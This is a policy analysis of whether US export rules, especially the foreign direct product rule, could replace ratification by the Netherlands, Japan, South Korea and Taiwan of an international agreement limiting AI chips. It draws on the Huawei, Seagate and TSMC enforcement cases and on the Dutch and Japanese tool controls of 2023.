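# US extraterritorial export rules as a substitute for allied ratification of an AI agreement

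## What an AI agreement would ask of chip-producing countries

Governments that want to limit the most advanced AI would probably have to do it through hardware. Developers train the largest models on thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, come from very few factories and use noticeable amounts of space and electricity. An agreement could therefore set rules on who may buy the chips, where they are kept and what their owners run on them. Discussion of such an agreement focuses on the United States and China because their companies build the leading models, but neither country makes most of the hardware. Taiwan makes most of the chips, South Korea makes most of the memory used with them, and Dutch, Japanese and American firms make most of the machines used to produce both.

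An agreement would thus depend on a few countries that might refuse to join or take years to do so. The United States already claims authority over many goods that foreign firms make outside its borders, on the ground that American technology helped to make them. It does this mainly through an export regulation called the foreign direct product rule. If US law already reaches a Dutch machine or a Taiwanese chip, an agreement might be able to manage without Dutch or Taiwanese consent. How far this could work depends on what the agreement needs from these countries, which is much more than a promise about exports.

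### Who makes AI hardware

American firms lead in chip design, the first step in the supply chain. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. Nvidia and other chip designers lay out their chips with software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, which together hold over 85% of the market, according to *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026). Synopsys and Cadence are American, and Siemens EDA is the Oregon-based subsidiary of a German group.

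Nvidia owns no chip factories and orders its chips from TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC had 75% of the world's contract chipmaking in the third quarter of 2026, up from 72% a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026). Samsung of South Korea came second with 6.4% and SMIC of China third with 5%. Those figures cover all chips, including cheap ones. Scher and colleagues put TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips at around 90%.

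An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory mounted next to the processor. Three firms make nearly all of it. In Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), SK Hynix has 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%. Samsung may since have overtaken SK Hynix. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reported an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter against SK Hynix's $7.6 billion. The estimate is rough because Bernstein inferred it from regional export statistics, but which of the two is ahead hardly matters to a treaty negotiator, since both are Korean.

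Chip fabs depend on toolmakers. ASML of the Netherlands had revenue of $27.5 billion in 2025 and is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*. The next companies in that ranking are Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA. All are American except Tokyo Electron, which is Japanese and makes roughly nine in ten of the machines that coat silicon wafers with light-sensitive film and develop the film after exposure.

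This section refers to the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as the allied producer states. Each controls at least one step in chip production that the others cannot easily replace. So does the United States, whose tools and design software give it a legal basis for applying its export rules to factories in other countries.

### Ratification, entry into force and non-parties

A state usually joins a large treaty in two steps. First, its representative signs the text, which commits the state to little more than not defeating the treaty's purpose before ratification. Then, after getting whatever approval its constitution requires, the state ratifies the treaty, which means it formally consents to be bound. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must approve. The Dutch parliament and the Japanese Diet must also approve treaties, as must South Korea's National Assembly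 if a treaty restricts sovereignty. Any of these bodies can take years to approve a treaty or can reject it.

A treaty enters into force when it meets a condition set by its drafters, commonly a number of ratifications, a list of states that must ratify, or both. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, needed ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and forty other states, and entered into force in 1970. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 names 44 states that must all ratify. Several have not, including the United States and China, so the treaty has never entered into force. The drafters of an AI agreement would have to decide whether to require ratification by specific chip-producing states. If they listed the Netherlands and South Korea, the agreement could not start without them, but either country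 could hold it up.

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a non-party without its consent. If the United States and China ratified an AI agreement and the Netherlands did not, the Dutch government could let ASML sell to anyone without breaching the agreement, and international inspectors would have no right under it to enter Dutch data centres. A non-party can still accept particular obligations in writing without joining, and the parties can put pressure on it through their own domestic law, such as US export rules.

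### Two proposals

The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, is the more demanding of the two proposals that best show what chip producers would face. It is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until researchers know how to do so safely. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs) and place runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP under supervision. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body under it would do the counting and monitoring.

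To make those limits enforceable, the draft would also require any cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept at a declared and monitored site. The threshold is sixteen because an undeclared cluster of that size could run small experiments but would take a long time to complete a banned run. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at low precision, so sixteen of them running at half their rated speed perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup>. At that rate, a developer would need 7.3 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>.

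The draft sets several deadlines that run from the day the agreement enters into force, but it does not say what would bring it into force and has no clause on signature or ratification. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by Washington and Beijing to attract nearly every other country by offering access to AI infrastructure and sanctioning those reluctant to join. They do not propose leaving out the chip-producing countries, but nothing in the text would prevent the agreement from starting with two ratifications. On that reading, it could be in force while ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix were all based in non-party states.

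Chip producers are much more central to the second proposal, a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the NPT's export clause, which Belfield (2024) describes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (published online in July 2025). Members would refuse to sell large quantities of the best AI chips to any country that an international AI agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. The commitment is mainly about exports, though members would also have to adopt the safeguards at home and track their own chips. Its scope is narrow, since by Belfield's figures these chips make up less than 1% of all high-end chips.

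Because so few countries are part of the supply chain, Belfield thinks the agreement needs the active participation of only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. China is not on that list, and Belfield thinks an agency of US allies is more likely than one that includes China. Scher and colleagues put the consent of the United States and China first, as the two powers that could race each other, while Belfield starts with the countries that could withhold supplies.

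### Five tasks for a producer state

The two proposals' demands on a chip-producing country fall into five tasks. Any substitute for ratification has to perform these tasks, unless someone shows that the agreement can work without them.

1. Deny exports to third countries. Both proposals include this. In the MIRI draft, sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-parties face a presumption of denial, and even other advanced chips, down to fairly old generations, need authorisation. Trade among the parties is not free either. Chip sales would normally go through, but a sale of equipment would need consensus in the Executive Council. ASML could not ship a lithography machine to TSMC, with the Netherlands and Taiwan both inside the agreement, unless Beijing as well as Washington agreed.

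2. Limit production and use at home. Under the MIRI draft a fab or memory plant that the technical body cannot monitor must stop making AI chips until it can, and the council may cap total yearly output. Domestic data centres come under the training limits. The draft also restricts research into better AI chips and better ways of making them, which for companies that live by selling the next generation is probably the most expensive clause in the text. Belfield's version is lighter: members would apply the agency's safeguards to training on their own soil.

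3. Report and count chips. Within 120 days of entry into force, each party in the MIRI draft must find its covered clusters, move them to declared sites and hand over a register with locations, quantities and serial numbers, which it then updates every 90 days. (The draft's own appendix allows two years for finding the smallest clusters, so the 120 days look optimistic.) Counting would begin at the factory, with memory and logic chips, and any later transfer would need 14 days' notice and approval. Belfield would start with a registry of the best chips, which could run at first on reports from six companies, TSMC and Nvidia among them.

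4. Admit inspectors. The MIRI draft provides for continuous checks at declared data centres and for challenge inspections of suspected sites, with access within 24 hours of the council's call. Belfield suggests random audits of suppliers, from fabs to data centres. In both cases foreigners, or at least outsiders, would walk through some of the most secretive factories in the world.

5. Bind the state durably and reciprocally. A promise that lapses with the next election is worth little to a rival who has given something up in return. The MIRI draft has unlimited duration, and a state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, ship out or disable its covered clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. For Taiwan or South Korea that would mean dismantling a leading national industry. Reciprocity is the other half: the producer accepts limits because the United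 States, China and the other producers accept them too, and it gets a voice and a way to complain.

Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council can amend the agreement by its own consensus, while the other parties can only recommend changes. The Dutch or Korean parliament would therefore be ratifying obligations that the United States and China could later rewrite between themselves. Scher and colleagues expect the council to grow, and they mention states with specific leverage over AI development as candidates, a description that fits every chip producer. Without a seat, a producer has less reason to ratify, and the two powers would be more tempted to find a substitute for its ratification.

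### A weak claim and a strong claim

The claim that US export rules could replace allied ratification has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, a chip-producing country may stay outside the agreement as long as its exports follow the agreement's rules. The United States then needs to secure only the first task and enough of the third to know what crosses the border. In the strong version, the agreement also need not bind the producer's own fabs and data centres. This version extends to the second and fourth tasks and the rest of the third. It needs separate evidence, because a country can follow every export rule and still use its own chips however it likes at home.

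By the MIRI draft's figures, a data centre with the capacity of 10,000 H100s would pass the 10<sup>24</sup> limit in about 1.2 days. If a Korean company built one with chips that had never left the country, satellites would easily detect the building and its power supply, but they could not show whether the owner was running an old model for customers or training a new one. Scher and colleagues think reasonable assurance on that point needs some mix of cameras, measurements, devices on the chips and people on site.

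Still, the strong claim has some support. No allied producer state is close to the United States or China in building frontier models. Scher and colleagues guess that if those two stopped, the next closest competitor would need a couple of years to catch up, which would leave time to notice and respond. Producers also rely on one another, and on American suppliers, for tools and parts. Belfield points out that the best chips are hard to stockpile, because a new generation makes the old one uncompetitive within years or even months. A government that acted against the agreement at home would therefore soon need tools, parts or new chips that the others could withhold.

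That last argument fits Belfield's scenario better than the one Scher and colleagues have in mind. Chips go out of date quickly because the frontier keeps moving. Under an agreement that halts large training runs and restrains chip research, the frontier would barely move, and three-year-old processors would keep their value. A cut-off would then take much longer to have an effect. The strong claim is therefore weakest under the strictest agreements, which also have the greatest need to cover every data centre.

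Even the weak claim is hard to reconcile with the proposals as written, because both treat chips as a reward for joining. The MIRI draft reserves AI chips and chipmaking capacity for parties. Scher and colleagues describe the ability to make and own chips, without other states taking protective action, as a positive incentive to join. If Taiwan stayed outside, American toolmakers, and ASML if the Netherlands had joined, would face a presumption against equipping TSMC, which makes the chips for the parties' own data centres. If the Netherlands stayed outside instead, the parties would be denying AI chips to the only country that makes EUV machines, with no treaty right to control where those machines go. The problem is more direct in Belfield's scheme, where the members' power to withhold chips comes from having the producers as members.

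The parties could carry out the denial to force the producer to join. That threat does not seem credible today, because the United States wants all the chips TSMC can make. It would be more credible under an agreement to halt AI progress, since the parties would want fewer new chips. They could also exempt producers that follow the export rules. Scher and colleagues propose something similar for Taiwan, which would accept the agreement's principles and inspections without signing. But an exemption that required only export compliance would give producers the main benefit of membership, their chips and tools, in return for the first of the five tasks. Other importers would ask for the same terms, and producers considering ratification would have less reason to ratify.

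## How the foreign direct product rule works: Huawei, 2019–2020

Of the five tasks an AI agreement would set for a chip-producing country, denying exports is the one American law already comes closest to achieving. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces, govern trade in civilian goods, software and technology, including those with military uses. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they cover, with some exclusions, everything inside the United States and everything of US origin anywhere in the world. They also cover a foreign-made item if it contains more than a set share of controlled American content (the de minimis rule), or if its maker used American technology, software or equipment to produce it (the foreign direct product rule, or FDPR). Either rule is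 enough on its own, so a Dutch machine with too little American content to meet the de minimis threshold can still fall under the FDPR because of how it was made.

Many sales of items that fall under the EAR do not need a licence. The seller has to check whether the regulations require one for the particular item, buyer, country and use.

### The product, the American input and the destination

By April 2026 the EAR contained ten versions of the FDPR, most written since 2020. BIS's *foreign direct product rules analysis table* describes each under similar headings, which reduce to three elements.

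1. The foreign product. Some versions cover only listed items, such as satellites or AI chips. The version for Huawei covers any product at all, from a processor to a hard disk.

2. The American input. The product qualifies if it is the "direct product" of listed US technology or software, as when an engineer draws up a chip design with American design software. It also qualifies if it comes from a plant, or a "major component" of a plant, that is itself the direct product of listed US technology or software.

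3. The destination. Depending on the version, this is a country, a company or a use. In most versions the seller must have "knowledge" of it. Under the EAR that includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer such awareness from a deliberate failure to look.

The rule covers more than the phrase "major component" suggests. BIS defines the phrase as equipment essential to producing an item, including testing equipment. When a company asked in 2020 what "essential" meant, BIS answered that listed equipment counts if it plays a part in any stage of production, from product engineering to quality assurance. BIS (2022) confirmed that this definition applies to every version of the FDPR. A factory with hundreds of machines therefore comes under the rule even if only one inspection tool qualifies. A machine that a Japanese company built with listed American technology has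 the same effect. Three of the world's five largest toolmakers are American, so any leading chip plant very likely has at least one such machine.

The US government introduced the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) in 1959 to cover military products that foreign companies made with American technology. For sixty years it stayed narrow and caused little controversy. The main version applied only if the finished item was under national security controls, the technology behind it was sensitive enough to require a written assurance from its recipient, and the item was going to one of a group of countries that includes China and Russia. Separate versions dealt with military goods and satellites, but no version covered an ordinary commercial product such as a phone chip.

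### Counting American content

The de minimis rule rests on one calculation:

US share (%) = value of controlled US content ÷ value of the foreign-made item × 100

The exporter uses fair market prices to calculate the share of the item's value that comes from controlled US content. For most destinations, including China, the item stays outside the EAR if that share is 25% or less. For a few heavily sanctioned countries, such as Iran and Cuba, the limit is 10%.

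Suppose a Dutch company wants to sell a Chinese chipmaker a $100 million machine containing $20 million of controlled US content, or 20% of its value. With a 25% threshold, the de minimis rule would not bring the machine under the EAR. With a 0% threshold it would, even if the only controlled US content were a single $1,000 part.

The company could also avoid a 25% threshold more easily than a 0% one. If its machine had $30 million of controlled US content, it could get down to 25% by replacing $5 million of that with European parts. Under a 0% threshold it would have to replace all $30 million, which could take many years for specialised parts such as the light sources that ASML makes in San Diego for its EUV machines. BIS has set the threshold at zero for some chipmaking machines since 2023, with exemptions for countries that have their own export controls on them.

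An American part counts as controlled content only if it would need a licence to go to the destination country by itself. If the Dutch machine contained $35 million of American parts, and $15 million of them could go to China without a licence, the controlled content would still be $20 million. Three exclusions mattered a great deal to Huawei. Exporters ignore licence requirements that exist only because of who the buyer is, and they don't count technology used to design or produce the item or tools that stayed in the factory.

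### Licences and penalties

When a sale needs a licence, the seller applies to BIS, which can approve the sale, approve it with conditions, or refuse it. If the buyer is a company that the US government considers a threat, BIS usually applies a presumption of denial.

BIS has no police powers in Taiwan or the Netherlands, but one reason for companies there to comply is the risk of a fine. Fines can reach twice the value of the unlawful sales, according to TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei*, and a company with American customers or subsidiaries has good reason to pay.

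A denial order is a more serious threat. BIS listed the effects of one in its *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC and Seagate Singapore International Headquarters*, a disk drive maker. Such an order bars anyone from exporting or re-exporting items subject to the EAR to the company, financing its purchases of them, or installing, maintaining or repairing the ones it already has. A chip plant would get no spare parts or servicing from Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA, and production would probably break down before long.

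The penalty and the legal claim therefore both depend on American tools. A company comes under the FDPR because it uses them, and it obeys because they need American parts and engineers. A company that found other tools would escape both the rule and most of the punishment, which gives foreign toolmakers a selling point. Allied governments could not easily apply such a rule themselves. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that no ally had a meaningful equivalent of the FDPR.

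### Huawei on the Entity List, 2019

On 16 May 2019 BIS put Huawei, the Chinese phone and telecoms equipment maker, and 68 of its non-US affiliates on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. Prosecutors in New York had charged Huawei with conspiring to obstruct the US sanctions authorities over business involving Iran. BIS added another 46 affiliates in August 2019. A temporary licence, which BIS renewed until August 2020, let companies keep supporting Huawei's existing networks and phones.

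American companies now needed permission to sell to Huawei, but TSMC did not. Huawei designed its own phone processors, and TSMC made them in Taiwan using American tools. The Entity List entry required a licence for all items subject to the EAR, but these chips were not subject to it. They were not of US origin, and they contained little or no American content under the de minimis rule, which did not count the design software or the factory tools. The FDPR did not apply either, because it still covered only items under national security controls, which did not include phone processors.

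TSMC could legally keep supplying Huawei for another year after Huawei was put on the Entity List, because a listing restricts only the purchase of goods that US export rules already cover. To stop the sale of TSMC's Taiwanese-made chips to Huawei, BIS had to extend the rules to cover them.

### The two rules of 2020

BIS made a first attempt on 15 May 2020. The rule, in the Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), covered chip designs that Huawei produced with listed American software. It also covered chips that a foreign plant, such as a foundry making chips to other companies' designs, made from Huawei's designs with equipment derived from listed American technology. One essential machine of that kind on the production line was enough, even if it only tested the chips. Foundries could still deliver chips already in production if they shipped them before 14 September.

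The rule covered only Huawei's own designs, so Huawei could still buy finished chips that another company had designed. The condition was also hard to apply, because several companies often contribute to one design. Some companies told BIS in their comments that they could not investigate their customers' supply and design chains so deeply. One trade association asked for an exemption for older generations of technology. BIS refused the exemption but dropped the design condition altogether in *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020).

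On 17 August 2020, the rule began to apply regardless of who had designed a product. It covered anything made directly from listed American technology or software, or in a plant with listed American-derived equipment, if Huawei was a party to the sale or if the product would go into something that Huawei made, bought or ordered. BIS would presume that licence applications should be denied, but would consider items case by case if they could support only 4G and older networks. It also added 38 more Huawei affiliates in 21 countries to the Entity List.

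The Commerce Department (2020) said the aim was to restrict foreign-made chips "to the same degree as comparable U.S. chips". BIS also complained of an "uneven playing field", in which some sellers needed licences to sell to Huawei while others with comparable products did not. Lawyers still dispute whether international law permits such a rule.

An ordinary phone processor shows how the tests work together. A Taiwanese plant makes the processor with a US-built etching tool, which removes material from the wafer to form the circuits.

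The de minimis rule does not apply, because the tool stays in the factory and the chip has 0% American content. The old national security version of the FDPR does not apply either, because the chip is not under national security controls.

Under the Huawei version of August 2020, any product qualifies, so the processor does. The American company built the etching tool with listed US technology, and the tool plays a part in production, so it is a major component of the plant. Everything then depends on the destination:

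- If the plant sells the chip to a German carmaker for its own cars, this version does not apply and no licence is necessary.
- If it sells the chip to Huawei, it needs a licence and will probably not get one.
- If it sells the chip to a factory in Vietnam that assembles phones for Huawei, it needs a licence as well, because the chip will go into a product that Huawei ordered.
- If it sells the chip to a listed Huawei office in Taiwan, it still needs a licence. The rule covers in-country transfers, meaning a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, as well as exports.
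- If it sells the chip to a start-up that secretly buys for Huawei, the rule applies only if the plant knew or had strong reason to suspect it.

The table shows how the treatment of this chip changed in fifteen months.

| Who designed the chip, and who buys it | May 2019 | After 15 May 2020 | After 17 August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei designed it and buys it | No licence | Licence | Licence |
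| Another company designed it, and Huawei buys it | No licence | No licence | Licence |
| Another company designed it, and a German carmaker buys it | No licence | No licence | No licence |

### Suppliers stop selling

Most suppliers obeyed within a month. TSMC, which gave up one of its largest customers, has denied making any deliveries to Huawei after September 2020, according to Heise's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. In its Seagate order, BIS collected other companies' statements from the time. Micron stopped shipping on 14 September and the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics on 15 September. SK Hynix applied for a licence, while Sony, Kioxia, Renesas and other Japanese companies were looking for customers to replace Huawei.

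This is probably the best evidence for the weak claim, that US rules can secure an ally's exports without its ratification. Companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Europe cut off a major customer because of a rule that none of their parliaments had voted on. But the circumstances were favourable. The rule named one customer that everyone in the industry knew, and rising demand for chips in late 2020 made it easier to sell the freed capacity to someone else. An AI agreement would restrict sales to every buyer in every non-party state, possibly for decades, and would cost suppliers more.

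The effect on Huawei was severe. It shipped more phones than any other company in the second quarter of 2020, but by 2021 it was no longer among the top five. Huawei's accounts show that revenue fell by 28.6% in 2021, and revenue from its consumer business, which is mainly phones, fell by about half, to 243 billion yuan. Part of the drop came from Huawei's sale of its cheaper phone brand, Honor, in November 2020, but Huawei sold Honor largely because the brand could not get parts while Huawei owned it.

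Huawei survived, however. In August 2023 it released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with an advanced processor made by the Chinese foundry SMIC. The FDPR had set Huawei's phone business back about three years, and had given the company and the Chinese government a strong reason to build a supply chain that the US could not cut off.

### Seagate's disk drives

Only three companies make hard disk drives. Two announced that they would no longer sell to Huawei without a licence, but the third, Seagate, kept selling. It supplied about 7.4 million drives, worth $1.1 billion, between August 2020 and September 2021.

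Seagate had looked only at the last stage of its manufacturing process and seen no problem there, but BIS looked at the whole process. Seagate's plants used an automated laser system to find tiny pits and bumps on the disks, and other machines to etch and deposit thin films. All of these machines were direct products of listed American technology, so each was a major component of the plant, and any drive it had helped to make fell under the rule. Neither disk drives nor most of these machines have any particular military importance.

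The case shows how much a company can gain by continuing to sell when its competitors stop. In a message that BIS later quoted, Huawei said its business with Seagate would pass $600 million in 2020, up from less than $400 million in 2019. Huawei named Seagate a strategic supplier, and Seagate extended it more than a billion dollars in temporary credit. In January 2021, one of the toolmakers warned Seagate that using its machines triggered the rule, but Seagate kept shipping to Huawei for another eight months.

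In April 2023 Seagate admitted to 429 violations and agreed to pay $300 million in twenty equal quarterly instalments. The penalty was 27% of the value of the sales but more than twice the profit BIS (2023) estimated Seagate had made on them. Seagate also had to accept three audits, and BIS imposed a five-year denial order but suspended it as long as the company kept to the terms.

For an AI agreement, the delay is more worrying than the size of the fine. More than two and a half years passed between the first unlawful shipment and the penalty, and by then Huawei had received all its drives. Such a delay would matter more for AI chips than for disk drives, which are replaceable, because a buyer could finish many training runs in that time. The Seagate case is also weak evidence of whether foreign companies fear BIS, because Seagate runs its business from California.

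More recently, the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over $72 million in sales of controlled goods and software to Huawei between 2020 and 2024 (Morales 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*). Bosch cooperated with the investigation and avoided criminal prosecution, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*. The case may have rested on American-origin items and not on the FDPR. It still suggests that a large European company will pay a penalty rather than risk its business in the United States, but also that such sales can go on for four years.

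### TSMC dies in Huawei's AI chips

The most important case for AI involves TSMC, which, unlike Seagate, says it did not know it was supplying Huawei. In autumn 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found that TSMC had made the die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. US investigators looked into Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose orders matched the Huawei part, and TSMC suspended shipments to it. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China chips suitable for AI that were made at 7 nanometres or more advanced nodes, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). Sophgo denied any connection with Huawei, but BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025.

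TelecomLead, citing an April 2025 Reuters report, put the number of dies at nearly 3 million and the possible penalty at more than $1 billion. If that penalty was the legal maximum of twice the transaction value, TSMC earned more than $500 million from the orders, or about $170 a die. That is little revenue for a company of TSMC's size, and its managers seem unlikely to have knowingly risked their access to American tools for it.

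TSMC could have missed Huawei's involvement because the design file and order a foundry receives don't prove who drew the design or who will use the chip. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* makes this point in TSMC's defence but adds that the order should have raised suspicion. The die had tens of billions of transistors and must have been very expensive to develop, yet it came from a little-known company with links to a maker of bitcoin-mining hardware. Since the Huawei version of the FDPR depends on the seller's knowledge, TSMC's liability would depend on whether these were warning signs that it chose to ignore. TSMC has since become more careful and dropped another customer, PowerAIR of Singapore, after an internal review.

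The diversion was large by the standards of the proposed agreements. Huawei's newer Ascend 910C uses two dies, so 3 million dies could make up to 1.5 million processors. Even if each processor had only half the capacity of an Nvidia H100, their combined capacity would be nearly 47,000 times what the MIRI draft would allow outside declared sites.

Enforcement therefore failed at different points in the Seagate and TSMC cases. The government could see Seagate's sales, and a competitor announced on stage that it had stopped selling to Huawei while Seagate continued, so BIS needed only the will to enforce its rule. In the TSMC case, nobody outside the deal with Sophgo seems to have noticed the problem until an engineer opened a finished processor, and by then the dies were in China. Unlike a larger fine, the chip registries in both proposed agreements might have revealed the buyer sooner, provided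 that inspectors could follow the dies from TSMC to the computer that used them. But a registry would require access to TSMC's records and to the buyer's site, and the FDPR does not routinely give the United States either.

### Huawei's chip supply in 2026

Huawei was still using foreign parts in its best AI processors five years after the cut-off. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had found TSMC dies and an older type of high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in several samples of the Ascend 910C. Huawei may have obtained the memory through resellers, because Samsung and SK Hynix could sell it to most other Chinese buyers without a licence until December 2024. Huawei has been preparing for such stocks to run out. It announced in September 2025 that its next Ascend processors, due from early 2026,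 would use high-bandwidth memory of its own design.

Huawei depends mainly on SMIC for new dies. SMIC has no EUV machines, but it can make chips comparable to those TSMC was making for Huawei in 2020, though probably at higher cost and with more defects. How many it can make for Huawei in 2026 is uncertain. Losing free access to TSMC has left Huawei in a much weaker position than it would otherwise be in, though still a much stronger one than the Commerce Department likely wanted when it issued the August 2020 rule.

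SMIC also shows the limits of the FDPR. Its plants contain American tools, so, like TSMC, it needs a licence under the rule to make chips for Huawei. TSMC obeyed because it had American suppliers and customers to lose. SMIC has been on the Entity List since December 2020, and the Chinese government wants it to supply Huawei, so it has little to lose from further American penalties. If China joined an AI agreement, the Chinese government would have to control SMIC, and the United States would need the FDPR mainly for the companies that have so far been most willing to comply with it.

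## The chip controls of 2022–2025 and the Dutch, Japanese and Korean response

The Huawei rules cut off one company, but on 7 October 2022 BIS set out to keep all of China from buying advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It could control the chips, most of which came from Taiwan, by extending the FDPR. It had no such rule for the machines, so Dutch and Japanese companies could sell China much of the equipment that American toolmakers no longer could.

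Over the next three years the Netherlands and Japan changed their own export rules, while the United States applied its rules directly to South Korea's memory makers. None of the three countries ratified a treaty. Their cases show how far American pressure can restrict a producer state's exports, and how long that takes.

### What the October 2022 rules left open

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) put the most powerful AI chips, the computers containing them and certain chipmaking tools on the US control list. BIS also restricted supplies to any Chinese plant that made advanced chips. CSIS gives the thresholds as 16 nanometres or below for logic chips, 18 nanometres or below for DRAM (working memory) and 128 layers or more for NAND (storage memory).

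Two new versions of the FDPR extended the chip controls abroad, one for AI chips and one for items going into Chinese supercomputers. TSMC now needed a licence to send a powerful AI chip from Taiwan to China, no matter who had designed it.

BIS restricted people as well as goods. "U.S. persons", a term that covers American companies and citizens, needed a licence to help an advanced Chinese chip plant, even if the work involved only foreign goods. An American engineer at a Dutch toolmaker could not service the company's machines in such a plant without a licence. A year later, BIS relaxed this rule for Americans who work for companies from closely allied countries.

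The controls left a gap for foreign-made tools, because a Dutch or Japanese machine below the 25% de minimis threshold generally stayed outside the EAR. Tokyo Electron could often equip an advanced Chinese plant without a licence, while Applied Materials could not. BIS later found that the Chinese companies it was worried about had kept buying foreign-made tools. According to CSIS, Chinese companies also got American tools and spare parts through partners in other countries.

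Many companies predicted this in comments that BIS answered in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), warning that foreign manufacturers would "design out" American parts and that customers would turn to suppliers beyond the reach of US rules. Some wanted BIS to wait for other countries to agree, as Congress had said it preferred in the 2018 law behind the regulations. BIS replied that the matter was too urgent to wait and that it was acting "pending adoption through the Wassenaar Arrangement".

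The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is a group of 42 states that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control. It is not a treaty, and each member applies the lists through its own law. BIS had little reason to expect help from it. CSIS points out that every member, including Russia, must agree to a new item, and that adding one can take up to three years even when things go well. The founding document also rules out measures aimed at a particular state. The United States therefore had to ask the Netherlands and Japan directly if it wanted them to act against China soon.

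### The Dutch and Japanese measures of 2023

Officials from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding in Washington in late January 2023. They published no text, and two years later CSIS was still calling it a "reported" deal. In March 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments announced that they would control exports of more chipmaking tools, and each did so under existing law.

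The Dutch government issued its Regulation on Advanced Production Equipment for Semiconductors in June 2023. From September, companies needed a licence to export ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines, which print through a thin layer of water, and some tools for depositing thin films. EUV machines already needed a licence, and the government had not let ASML ship any to China. The legal basis was Article 9 of the European Union's dual-use regulation, which allows a member state, for reasons of public security or human rights, to control items that are not on the EU's common list.

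In July 2023, Japan began requiring licences to export 23 more types of chipmaking tool, covering steps from cleaning and etching to lithography and inspection. It acted under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949, which lets the government require licences for goods that could endanger international peace and security. Neither the Japanese nor the Dutch measure named China, but both were widely understood to be aimed at Chinese customers.

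In 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments controlled these tools even though the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had not agreed to do so. Their laws allow national listings without Wassenaar's consent, and the arrangement sets only a minimum for its members. A 2026 CSIS commentary was therefore wrong to describe the two governments as unable to act outside it. The mistake is understandable, because allied ministries have built their export controls around the Wassenaar lists and rarely depart from them.

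Japan began enforcing its controls nine and a half months after the American rules, and the Netherlands almost eleven months after them. That was much faster than the Wassenaar Arrangement would probably have acted, and faster than most treaties take effect. The NPT, for example, took twenty months from signature to entry into force. But the delay was long enough for Chinese companies to stock up. CSIS cites a *Financial Times* analysis of customs data in which China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023. Most of the equipment came from the Netherlands and Japan.

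An AI agreement could easily have the same problem. If a producer state announced in spring that it would restrict exports from autumn, buyers would have half a year to order as much as its factories could deliver. ASML's machines last for decades, so a few months of extra sales could equip a chip plant for the whole life of the agreement.

### What allied governments can control

The Dutch and Japanese measures were narrower than the American ones, partly because the two countries have fewer legal powers. The table summarises CSIS's comparison, which also covers South Korea and Taiwan.

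| Legal power | United States | Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Add an item to the national control list | Yes | Yes |
| Restrict sales to named foreign companies | Yes, through the Entity List | Only through sanctions in the Netherlands; narrower powers in the other three |
| Control unlisted items because of their intended use | Yes, including use in advanced chip production | Mostly for weapons of mass destruction and military uses |
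| Control services by citizens and companies | Yes, including help for advanced chip plants in China | Only for weapons of mass destruction |
| Control goods made abroad with national technology | Yes, through the FDPR | No meaningful equivalent |

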